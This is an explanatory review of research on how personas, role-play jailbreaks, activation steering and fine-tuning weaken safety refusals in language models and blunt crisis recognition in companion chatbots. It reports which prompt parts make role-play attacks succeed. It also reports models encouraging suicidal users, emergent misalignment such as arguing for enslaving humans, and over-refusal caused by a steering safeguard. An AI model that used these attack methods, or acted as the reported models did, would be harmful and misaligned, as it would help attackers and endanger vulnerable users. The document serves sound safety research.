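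Steering a model's internal activations can have different effects depending on the character in the prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model told to be evil still refused every harmful request when it wasn't steered. At one steering strength, it complied with 95% of them, while the ordinary assistant complied with 45% at the same strength. Steering seems to have amplified whichever character the prompt had set up, as it did not make the assistant sound evil at any strength.

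### The model still registers the harm

If a persona blocks refusal late in the model's processing, the model should still represent the request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal in the tokens that follow it. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model continued to represent the request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. *HARC* (2026) proposes that certain jailbreaks exploit this separation by suppressing refusal, whether or not the model represents the request as harmful.

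Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for the same pattern in role-play. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammar and requested format, and placed both in the same role-play prompt. Because the two prompts differed only in the request, they could measure how strongly the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones by subtracting its average internal states for the harmless versions from those for the harmful ones.

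They took this difference at two places. One was the request itself, and the other was the answer start, the short run of formatting tokens that the model reads just before it writes. At each place they compared the difference under role-play, w, with the difference for the plain request, r:

score = (w · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the distinction is as strong along its usual direction as it was without role-play, and a score of 0 means it has disappeared along that direction.

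Role-play worked very well as an attack on the four models in the main experiment: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Across two sets of harmful requests, their average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for plain requests and from 0% to 10.4% for requests in role-play.

On one set of requests, when role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but was only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model kept refusing despite the role-play, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. These ranges leave out Qwen3, which never refused in role-play and so couldn't be compared. The second set of requests showed the same pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues call it safety-relay attenuation, because the harm signal is present where the model reads the request but fades before the answer begins.

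The score at the request is stable partly because these models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request can't change the states there. Those instructions can change the states at the start of the answer, which comes after the whole prompt. For most of the models, the role-play prompts also lacked a system message that the plain requests had. Gemma, whose format doesn't allow such a message, showed the same fading, so the missing message is unlikely to be the whole cause.

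The model's internal states at the start of its answer influence whether it refuses. When the researchers added back the difference that role-play had removed from these states, without changing the prompt, refusals returned, reaching 100% in some settings. They chose those settings using the same requests they tested, so the result shows that a 100% refusal rate is possible but doesn't predict the rate on new requests.

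The fading also appeared outside the main experiment. Qwen3 still complied with 91.1% and 87.9% of the harmful requests in the two sets when it reasoned before answering. In Llama-3.1-70B, one of the role-play prompts raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. The score, averaged over all of the model's layers rather than only the late ones, fell from 0.74 at the request to 0.07 at the start of the answer.

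### Weak alone, strong in company

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much each part of their attack prompts contributed. They divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario that introduces the request, and output rules that specify the task and the answer's format, then tested all eight combinations on the same requests. The figures below are averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, and the remaining responses neither refused nor complied.

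| Added to the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Output rules | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and output rules | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and output rules | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona alone raised harmful compliance by only 3.7 percentage points, but it added 24.5 points when the output rules were already present and 31.2 when the scenario was. A company that tested only the persona would have missed most of this effect.

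The persona alone added 3.7 points and the scenario alone added 5.4, so the two together would have added about 9 if their effects simply summed. Together they added 36.6. The extra 27 points or so are the interaction effect, the part of a combined change that the sum of the separate effects does not explain.

Components do not always strengthen each other. Adding the persona to a prompt that already had both the scenario and the output rules raised compliance by 14.4 points, less than adding it to a prompt with either one alone. Compliance was already at 65.8% before the persona was added, so it had less room to rise.

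Refusal rates alone would not have shown some of these differences. Models refused about as often with the combination of persona and scenario as with the combination of scenario and output rules, but they gave harmful help in 50.5% of cases with the first and 65.8% with the second.

The exact effect sizes depend on some difficult judgments. Across all four models, the judging process marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues worked out what would happen if every uncertain label were wrong in the same direction. The scenario and the output rules would each still raise compliance when the other was present. The effect of adding the persona to both could disappear or reverse, although errors that consistent are unlikely.

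The components also depended on each other inside the model. Without changing the prompt, the researchers shifted the model's internal states at the start of the answer towards their average when the scenario was absent. On Llama, when the prompt contained the scenario and output rules, this cut harmful compliance by 54.5 points without a persona but only 14.1 points with one. On Gemma, it cut compliance by 71.7 points without a persona and 68.1 points with one, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 87.4 points when no persona was present. A company that used this shift as a safeguard would cause severe over-refusal.

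In Llama, a few small components carried part of the scenario's influence. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of three attention heads, which carry information between tokens, with their output from a prompt without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. But even before the replacement, the model gave useful answers to only 14.3% of the harmless requests, so the test is weak evidence about whether the repair would preserve normal helpfulness.

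### Drifting away from the assistant

The experiments so far push a model towards a character or place one in the prompt, but a model can also leave its default character during an ordinary conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, and averaged each model's internal states over up to 1,200 answers per role. These averages varied most along a line from bards, ghosts and tricksters to consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant close to the consultants' end.

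Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average state of the default assistant minus the average state of the roles. In Gemma, "romantic" was among the five roles furthest from the assistant's end of the main line. This is only one label in one model, but it suggests some romantic-partner personas may start far from the character that safety training shaped.

The researchers gave models a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the model gave a harmful second answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Moving away from the assistant persona seems to make harmful behavior possible but not inevitable.

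To study drift, Lu and colleagues had AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models under test, which had no system prompt or assigned role. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Triggers included emotional disclosure and requests to write in a particular voice, both of which a romantic companion app invites.

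A model's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on its position the turn before, which suggests that drift is reversible. In one case, Qwen began as a broker of inside information and gave unethical help, but after several practical questions it moved back towards the assistant and refused the next harmful request about half the time. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw a similar return in their long conversations, where characters faded and refusals recovered. But in a companion mode, the user may rarely ask practical questions and may keep sending messages that cause drift.

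Lu and colleagues then limited how far the state could move, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a state at 3 up to 5 and leaves a state at 8 unchanged. The "cap" is therefore a floor that acts only when the model drifts too far from the assistant. The researchers applied it at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, setting τ near the assistant's typical position.

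Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, so a cut of this size would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%.

The 60% figure concerns attacks. For emotional conversations, Lu and colleagues give no comparable rate, only individual cases. In one, a simulated user who had grown attached to Llama said they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model encouraged them. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama treated them as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In a similar conversation, Qwen missed a possible reference to suicide, but with capping it gently encouraged the user to connect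 with others. The researchers also used these cases to check their choice of settings, so the cases aren't an independent test.

Capping could conflict with the purpose of a permission, because an adult who turns on romantic role-play wants the model to leave its assistant character to some extent. Qwen still accepted the broker role with capping, which suggests that a capped model can play a part, but none of the four capability tests measured how well it stays in a permitted character. A looser floor might make the romance more convincing but weaken protection.

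Capping may also miss the effect that Zhong and Li found. They measured a cosine similarity of only 0.10 between their compliant persona and the Assistant Axis in Llama, so a model could become much more compliant while hardly moving along the axis. A monitor that tracks only this axis might not detect the change.

### From a steered persona to a content permission

These experiments suggest a plausible way spillover could happen. Permission to write romance might shift the model's state, which might weaken its refusal of a later request about weapons. Some evidence for such side effects comes from changes unrelated to harmful content. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), researchers used directions learned from harmless examples to steer models towards following instructions or producing JSON, a data format. This weakened refusals, and attacks that adapted to the model succeeded up to 99%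 of the time.

A steering vector is an artificial intervention. Zhong and Li added theirs at three times its reference strength and did not check whether any ordinary persona prompt moves the model's state that far. The persona rankings in *Persona Non Grata* also showed that steering and prompting can give different results.

The role-play experiments used real prompts, but these were written as attacks. Each prompt placed the harmful request inside one of four scenarios: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical study. A mature-content setting adds no such story, so it might change the model's internal activity at the start of the answer less than an attack does, or not at all. Switching off only an external filter would not change that activity, because it alters neither the prompt nor the weights.

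There is also some evidence that topics can be separated inside a model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and requests a model cannot carry out. But adding any one of them made models refuse almost everything, as if all 11 acted on the same mechanism.

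A permission is meant to remove refusals, however, and removing refusal directions had a more selective effect. On a broad pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused, removing the direction for inappropriate topics ended the refusal for 1.3% to 16.0% of prompts, depending on the model. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal did so for 69.5% to 87.1%. A permission that acted on a narrow direction might therefore leave most other refusals in place. But in another of Joad and colleagues' tests, removing a direction for general safety refusals made refusals collapse for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics together. The outcome seems to depend on how closely the change matches the topic it is meant to unlock.

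Model size is another limit. The experiments on the persona gate and on kinds of refusal used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in the role-play and Assistant Axis work had 70 billion. Lu and colleagues note that none of their models was a frontier or reasoning model. A commercial chatbot may or may not separate persona from refusal better than these models do. The companies can check, but outsiders can't because the weights are private.

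No experiment here turns a mature-content setting on and off while measuring the same model's internal states. Such a test could use the method of Chowdhury and colleagues. Researchers would ask matched harmful and harmless questions about weapons under both settings, with no persona in the prompt, and compare the scores at the start of the answer. If the score and the number of refusals both fell only with the permission on, that would implicate the permission itself. If nothing changed until they added a seductive character, the character or its combination with the permission would be the more likely cause.

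## What happens when a permission is trained in

A company can also allow new content by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, it affects every user unless the company keeps a separate model for verified adults or trains one model to check which permission tier applies.

No published study seems to have trained a model on sexual fiction and then measured how well it refused requests on other topics or recognized crises. The closest evidence comes from training on harmless instructions, fictional characters and deliberately bad advice.

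### One set of weights, many topics

Fine-tuning uses examples that pair a prompt with the answer the company wants. It starts from the current weights θ and looks for a change Δθ that makes those answers more likely, by minimizing

loss = −Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

The training loss covers only the training examples. If they are all love scenes, the model can also start answering questions about weapons without increasing the loss, because no example includes such a question.

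A toy model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a chatbot's refusal score for a request is the sum of two weights, one for sensitive requests in general and one for the specific topic. Every weight starts at 2, so erotica and weapons both score 4. The company then trains the model until the score for erotica is 0. The general weight and the erotica weight contribute equally to that score, so training lowers both from 2 to 0. The score for weapons therefore falls from 4 to 2, although no training example mentioned weapons.

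If the company adds examples of refused weapons requests, training has to keep the weapons score at 4. The smallest change that meets both goals lowers the general weight to about 0.7, lowers the erotica weight to about −0.7 and raises the weapons weight to about 3.3.

Real models have billions of weights that don't divide so neatly, but the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found suggest that refusals on different topics share some internal mechanisms.

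### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request. Ten examples that had no toxic content but taught the models to put obedience first had a similar effect on both.

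Ordinary instruction data also made the models less safe, though less than data designed as an attack did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their safety training as they learned new material, or that examples rewarding only helpfulness may have made them less inclined to avoid harm.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how reliably this happens. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of everyday instructions, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They repeated every training run five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a follow-up experiment, these runs produced 150 saved models, which they tested on 440 harmful requests in 44 categories.

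Both models fulfilled more harmful requests after training on either dataset, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

That gap of 9 percentage points is three times the spillover in the earlier example of romantic role-play and self-harm. A company that trained one model with a permission and one without could mistake a chance difference like this for spillover, or miss real spillover because of it. To tell the two apart, it would need to train several models of each kind. The models without the permission should also get the same amount of further training on ordinary text, since any fine-tuning might weaken refusals.

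In the follow-up experiment, the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same everyday questions. Harmful responses increased far less than with the original answers. Fraser and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from content that is new to the model rather than from the training process itself. Teaching a safety-trained model to write explicit fiction might therefore do a lot of damage, since the model has had little practice writing it.

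The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it became less likely to fulfill harmful requests. They suspect OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. If so, a company that takes precautions may avoid the safety losses seen in small open models.

### Measuring the loss

Three members of the same team later found that some apparent losses of safety are measurement errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They then tested the trained models on 1,840 unsafe prompts and judged the responses mainly with Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

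Two of the datasets called for answers of a single letter or word. After training on multiple-choice science questions, models often answered safety questions the same way, and Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for one with 8 billion. Much of this increase probably came from mislabeling, since a one-letter answer can't contain harmful instructions.

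Across the experiments, harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and only the smallest model, Llama-1B, was worse on average. The earlier study by Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery. It used different models, training settings and judges, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical.

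The choice of test questions can change whether training appears to make a model safer. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A company that reports only one of these tests could present the same training as improving or reducing safety.

Judges can also mistake lost ability for better safety. In one role-play experiment, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate for harmful requests written in cipher rose from 25% to 77.5% after fine-tuning. The researchers think the model had become worse at reading the cipher.

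### Training a character into the weights

Fine-tuning a model for role-play is closer to what a companion app might do. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each to play a different character from the RoleBench collection. The original model refused 98.5% of 520 harmful requests, while the trained copies refused 74.8% on average.

The loss depended heavily on the character. The copy trained as the horror villain Freddy Krueger refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking copy refused 88.9%, and the copy trained as Queen Catherine, a wise and formidable ruler, refused 94.0%. Since all four copies went through the same kind of training, the characters probably explain most of the difference.

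The same study proposes a remedy called SaRFT, which looks for training examples likely to weaken safety. It first compares how probable each example's answer is for the original model under different prompts:

role score = log(probability with the character prompt / probability with no prompt)

unsafe score = log(probability with an unsafe character prompt / probability with no prompt)

The unsafe prompt describes the same character and adds an instruction to ignore moral and legal limits. Suppose the character prompt makes one of Gaston's boasts twice as likely and the unsafe prompt makes it three times as likely. The role score is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, and the unsafe score is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. SaRFT flags the boast because the unsafe score is higher.

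The model still learns from every example, but training now has a second goal:

loss = imitation loss on all examples + λ × distance from the original model on flagged examples

The number λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior on the flagged examples. SaRFT flagged about 41% of Gaston's training data and 20% of Hawking's.

Zhao and colleagues tested SaRFT on ten characters: four mostly good, four mostly bad and two mixed. The table gives average refusal rates over three sets of harmful requests when training could change all of a model's weights.

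| Model | Before training | After ordinary role-play training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals, and role-play scores stayed about the same as with ordinary training. On Llama, a simpler version that applied the second goal to randomly chosen examples reached 82.9%. So about 10 of the 14 points recovered on that model came from keeping it near its original behavior on some of the data, and about 4 came from choosing the examples carefully.

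Companies often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This is not reliably safer than full training. With ordinary role-play training, LoRA preserved more refusals than full training on Llama (83.3% against 73.0%) but fewer on Gemma (85.7% against 91.4%).

Some failures also don't show up in refusal rates. One test question was what would happen if the user gave their mother a poisonous cleaning product to drink. After ordinary training, Gaston treated it as a joke and boasted about his own drinking. The SaRFT version called the idea ridiculous and warned, still in character, that it would be dangerous.

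Zhao and colleagues report totals for each set of requests, so their results don't show which kinds of harm worsened most. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, looked at particular categories of harm while varying the amount of villain dialogue. They chose 21 villains from RoleBench, including HAL 9000 and Lestat, and trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 25,458 dialogues each, with villains supplying between none and half of them. Because the total stayed the same, the comparison separates the effect of the villains from that of role-play training in general.

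As the share of villain dialogue rose, the model became better at playing characters but scored steadily lower on questions about offensiveness and about unfairness and bias. Tang and colleagues focused on these two categories because these had conflicted most with role-play skill in their earlier tests. Their benchmark is multiple-choice, so the lower scores show that the model became worse at identifying offensive or biased behavior, not necessarily that it produced more of it.

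A chatbot playing a villain is most likely to give an unsafe answer when the question closely matches the villain's story, as when a user asks the Joker about bombs. Tang and colleagues trained models to account for this overlap by writing two scores before each reply, one for role-play quality and one for safety, and using them to guide the answer. Extra training on risky pairings of villain and question teaches the models to favor safety in those cases. The average score for the two safety categories rose from 0.550 to 0.649 on Llama and from 0.645 to 0.722 on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Role-play quality improved on Llama but fell slightly on Mistral.

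If other characters have similar weak points, a romantic partner's weak point might be talk of jealousy or dying for love. Neither study tested romantic companions or conversations with suicidal users.

### Narrow bad training, broad bad behavior

Role-play training deliberately teaches a model a character. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on subjects far outside its training data, as if it had learned a bad character.

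Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including arguments for enslaving humans.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that bad advice has a similar effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer in any field caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

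To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each corresponding to a direction and active on only some inputs. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, picked 1,000 that had become much more active, and steered the model with each one.

Ten features had especially strong effects, and the strongest represented what the researchers call a toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. When OpenAI's reasoning models were trained to give bad answers, references to a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in their written reasoning.

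Narrow training plausibly has broad effects because the model already contains malicious characters. Such a character would often give harmful car advice, which a helpful assistant rarely does, so strengthening the character may be an easy way for training to make those answers more likely. The character then affects answers on other topics too. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats the reason for such broad effects as an open question.

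The damage can be easy to reverse. After the insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% after training on good advice in the same fields. Harmful training strengthened features linked to role-play, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those linked to refusal, empathetic language and crisis response.

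The weaker crisis-response features suggest that bad training in one field could also affect suicidal users. But the researchers measured the features on 44 prompts designed to provoke misaligned answers, not on conversations with people in crisis. They also relied partly on machine-generated descriptions to decide what each feature meant.

Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which is close to a model with every content permission. OpenAI had removed refusals from its training data and trained it to answer every request. The model didn't show general misalignment, but it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. In one case, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. A model that has missed the training in safe responses can therefore handle a crisis terribly without having become malicious.

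### Would lawful adult fiction act the same way?

Training a model on lawful adult fiction probably carries less risk of emergent misalignment than training it on bad advice. An adult who asks for a love scene and gets one has not been misled, unlike someone who asks about car repairs and gets dangerous advice. The purpose of an answer seems to affect what a model learns from it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when they trained a model on insecure code presented as educational.

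Vetter and colleagues came closer to testing fiction. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on the same content rewritten as model-generated pairs of instructions and responses clearly changed behavior.

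The synthetic examples changed both the question-and-answer form and the wording, which was model-generated, so either could explain the difference. Vetter and colleagues conclude that dark subject matter alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training left it slightly incoherent.

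A company that trains on published novels might therefore face less risk than one that uses another model to write thousands of requests and explicit replies. Companion products need dialogue, which resembles the riskier format. RoleBench, the source of Freddy Krueger's training data, also relies on dialogue that language models generated.

Training a model to write violent fiction could be riskier than training it to write romance if the model speaks as a cruel character throughout. A torturer's monologue is much closer than a tender sex scene to the villains that activated the misalignment features. This is a guess from related evidence, and an experiment could easily prove it wrong.

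Training a model on adult fiction could weaken its refusals even if it doesn't make the model malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats these as separate failures, because a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without showing bad intentions elsewhere. From examples of explicit fiction, the model learns to comply with requests it used to refuse. In the toy model, that was enough to lower the refusal score for weapons.

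A model may also learn suitable behavior but use it in the wrong setting. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments in which every training example was appropriate in its original setting. When the models were tested in settings where the learned behavior was inappropriate, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

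These tests were designed to find the expected mistake, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. But they show that checking each training example is not enough. A flirtatious reply may be lawful, well written and right for its scene, but a model that learns to flirt from thousands of such scenes may still do it when the user has stopped role-playing and needs help.

Researchers could test this directly by training some copies of a model on explicit fiction and others on the same amount of ordinary fiction, with several random seeds for each. They would then compare the copies' refusals on unrelated topics and responses to users in crisis. Tang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design, but it varied villain dialogue rather than sexual content and did not include crisis conversations.

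### Training a model to follow different rules

Training can also teach a model to treat permissions separately. Controllable Safety Alignment, a method published in 2024, trains one model to follow written safety rules that an authorized person places in the system prompt. For example, a game studio could permit violent text and a school could forbid it, both using the same model without retraining it.

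Unlike OpenAI's training method for GPT-5, Controllable Safety Alignment keeps the rules in the prompt and varies them, so the right answer to a request depends on which rules are present. A model that became more permissive regardless of the rules would do badly on examples with stricter ones. In the toy model, these stricter examples would stop training from lowering the general weight too far, as the added weapons refusals do.

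This is evidence that a permission trained into a model need not spread. A model can learn when a behavior is allowed as well as how to produce it. The method's scoring encourages this by rewarding helpful answers that follow the rules and penalizing helpful answers that break them.

A model that follows written rules can still fail to recognize a crisis. It can obey a rule to support suicidal users only if it first recognizes that a character's despair may be the user's own.

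## Recognizing a crisis inside role-play and companion modes

A suicidal user may never ask for anything a chatbot should refuse. A model decides whether to refuse by judging whether the requested text would be harmful, but recognizing a crisis requires judging the user's state of mind. A user who says they are tired of waking up hasn't requested anything, and no content rule forbids the sentence or a tender reply to it. A filter for forbidden content can therefore work perfectly and still miss the crisis. In a romantic role-play, a partner's promise to be together forever would pass any filter for sex or violence, but it could be dangerous if the user has just hinted at suicide.

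Outside fiction, current chatbots nearly always recommend help when a user explicitly mentions suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations, using no persona or system prompt. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and in 99.7% of them the first reply recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026.

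The chatbots differed much more after the simulated user refused help. The script allowed up to ten refusals and moved on as soon as a reply no longer recommended outside help. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80), which companion chatbots are designed to do.

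A chatbot can keep recommending outside help and still be unsafe. The Claude models rarely kept recommending it, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply to a user's refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about safety after the user changed the subject.

In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions, the newer one gave up sooner. A general model change like this could be mistaken for spillover from a companion mode launched at the same time.

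### What a fictional frame changes

In a story, the model has to work out whether "I can't go on without you" is a character's line, the user's own feeling, or both. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adults who used role-play companions. Some chose characters to match their mood, and one described a character as "like a mirror to my feelings".

Fiction makes a dark line weaker evidence of a crisis. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

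P(crisis | line) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of users are in crisis and half of them write a line expressing despair. In ordinary chat, perhaps 0.5% of other users write such a line, so about half of the users who write one are in crisis. In a tragic romance, where characters often despair, 10% of other users might write one, and the share in crisis falls to about 5%.

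About 5% of the dark lines in such stories come from a user in crisis, and a model that ignored these lines would give those users no help. A short question about how the user is doing does little harm compared with missing a crisis, so even 5% is a good reason to ask.

Researchers have similar trouble when they read the logs afterwards. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm. They had to revise their AI labeler's instructions many times before it could separate role-play from true statements. Two researchers read all 81 messages that the final version marked as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them.

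The role also affects which reply seems natural. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a small test in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers and talked to ten therapy and companion bots. All ten responded immediately to explicit suggestions of suicide or violence, but three, including both companions, supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". One companion was enthusiastic about being together there. That reply would be affectionate in a love story, but it also encourages a girl who may be planning to die. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* likewise reports clear progress on explicit statements by simulated young users and continuing failures on less direct ones.

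A chatbot can also fail by taking on a harsh role. In simulated therapy sessions for *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), a Character.AI persona spoke as a patient's abusive father and confirmed the patient's self-hatred. It also assessed risk less often than versions of ChatGPT and Gemini specialized for therapy. All of them responded similarly once they had identified a crisis, so the persona's main weakness in that experiment was in noticing one.

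The plot may matter as well as the character. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyzes the chats of two ChatGPT users who died by suicide, and argues that in one case the chatbot followed a familiar narrative arc in which a struggle ends in a poetic death. A close reading can't establish why the model wrote this, but a model that has learned from many stories may well continue a tragic one towards a tragic ending.

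Users of a companion mode expect a consistent character, and a company may train or score its model on staying in role. By that standard, dropping the character to ask a user about suicide counts as a failure. Deng and colleagues argue that keeping a persona coherent should never take priority over the user's safety. The version of Gaston trained with SaRFT warned a user without leaving his role, but a person in crisis might think the character's warning was part of the plot.

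A user can also pull the chatbot back into the scene by telling it to "stay in character," which both declines help and changes the subject. Nepal and colleagues tested a subject change with questions about medieval history, and the chatbots recommended outside help again in 53.6% of conversations. They were much more likely to do so if the user had disclosed an intent to act. Chatbots might be less likely to repeat the recommendation when the user returns to a love story, because the earlier scenes give the model a pattern to continue. One user in the logs Moore and colleagues studied had the chatbot write a message meant to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations.

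Finally, a long history can make a warning sign harder to notice. One despairing message is a small part of a story hundreds of messages long, and the model may have lost the earlier remarks that would explain it. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline at first but eventually gives an answer that violates its safeguards. A year later, OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognize indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time (*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026).

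Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that refusals recovered over a hundred rounds in character, which seems to contradict OpenAI's account. But the conversations in their study consisted of interviews and practical questions. A distressed user's history may instead contain hundreds of replies that treated despair as part of the story, and each one makes another more likely.

In the logs of harmed users, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romantic messages may not have caused this, since people who are already attached to a chatbot may talk to it longer.

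### Eight chatbots and six simulated users

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the safety organization FAR.AI tested companion apps and general assistants in the same simulated crises. They used the public versions of the products rather than the underlying models alone.

The companions were Replika and three characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create and chat with characters. The three characters, Best Friend, Bully Cheerleader and Therapist, all ran on the same model. The general assistants were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each in its default mode.

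An AI model played six users aged 13 to 68, each with a history, a set of warning signs and a way of speaking suited to Singapore. Each user appeared at an ideation stage, with passive thoughts of suicide but no specific plan, and at a planning stage, with an explicit plan. The researchers kept ten conversations of 20 turns for each combination of chatbot, user and stage, for a total of 960.

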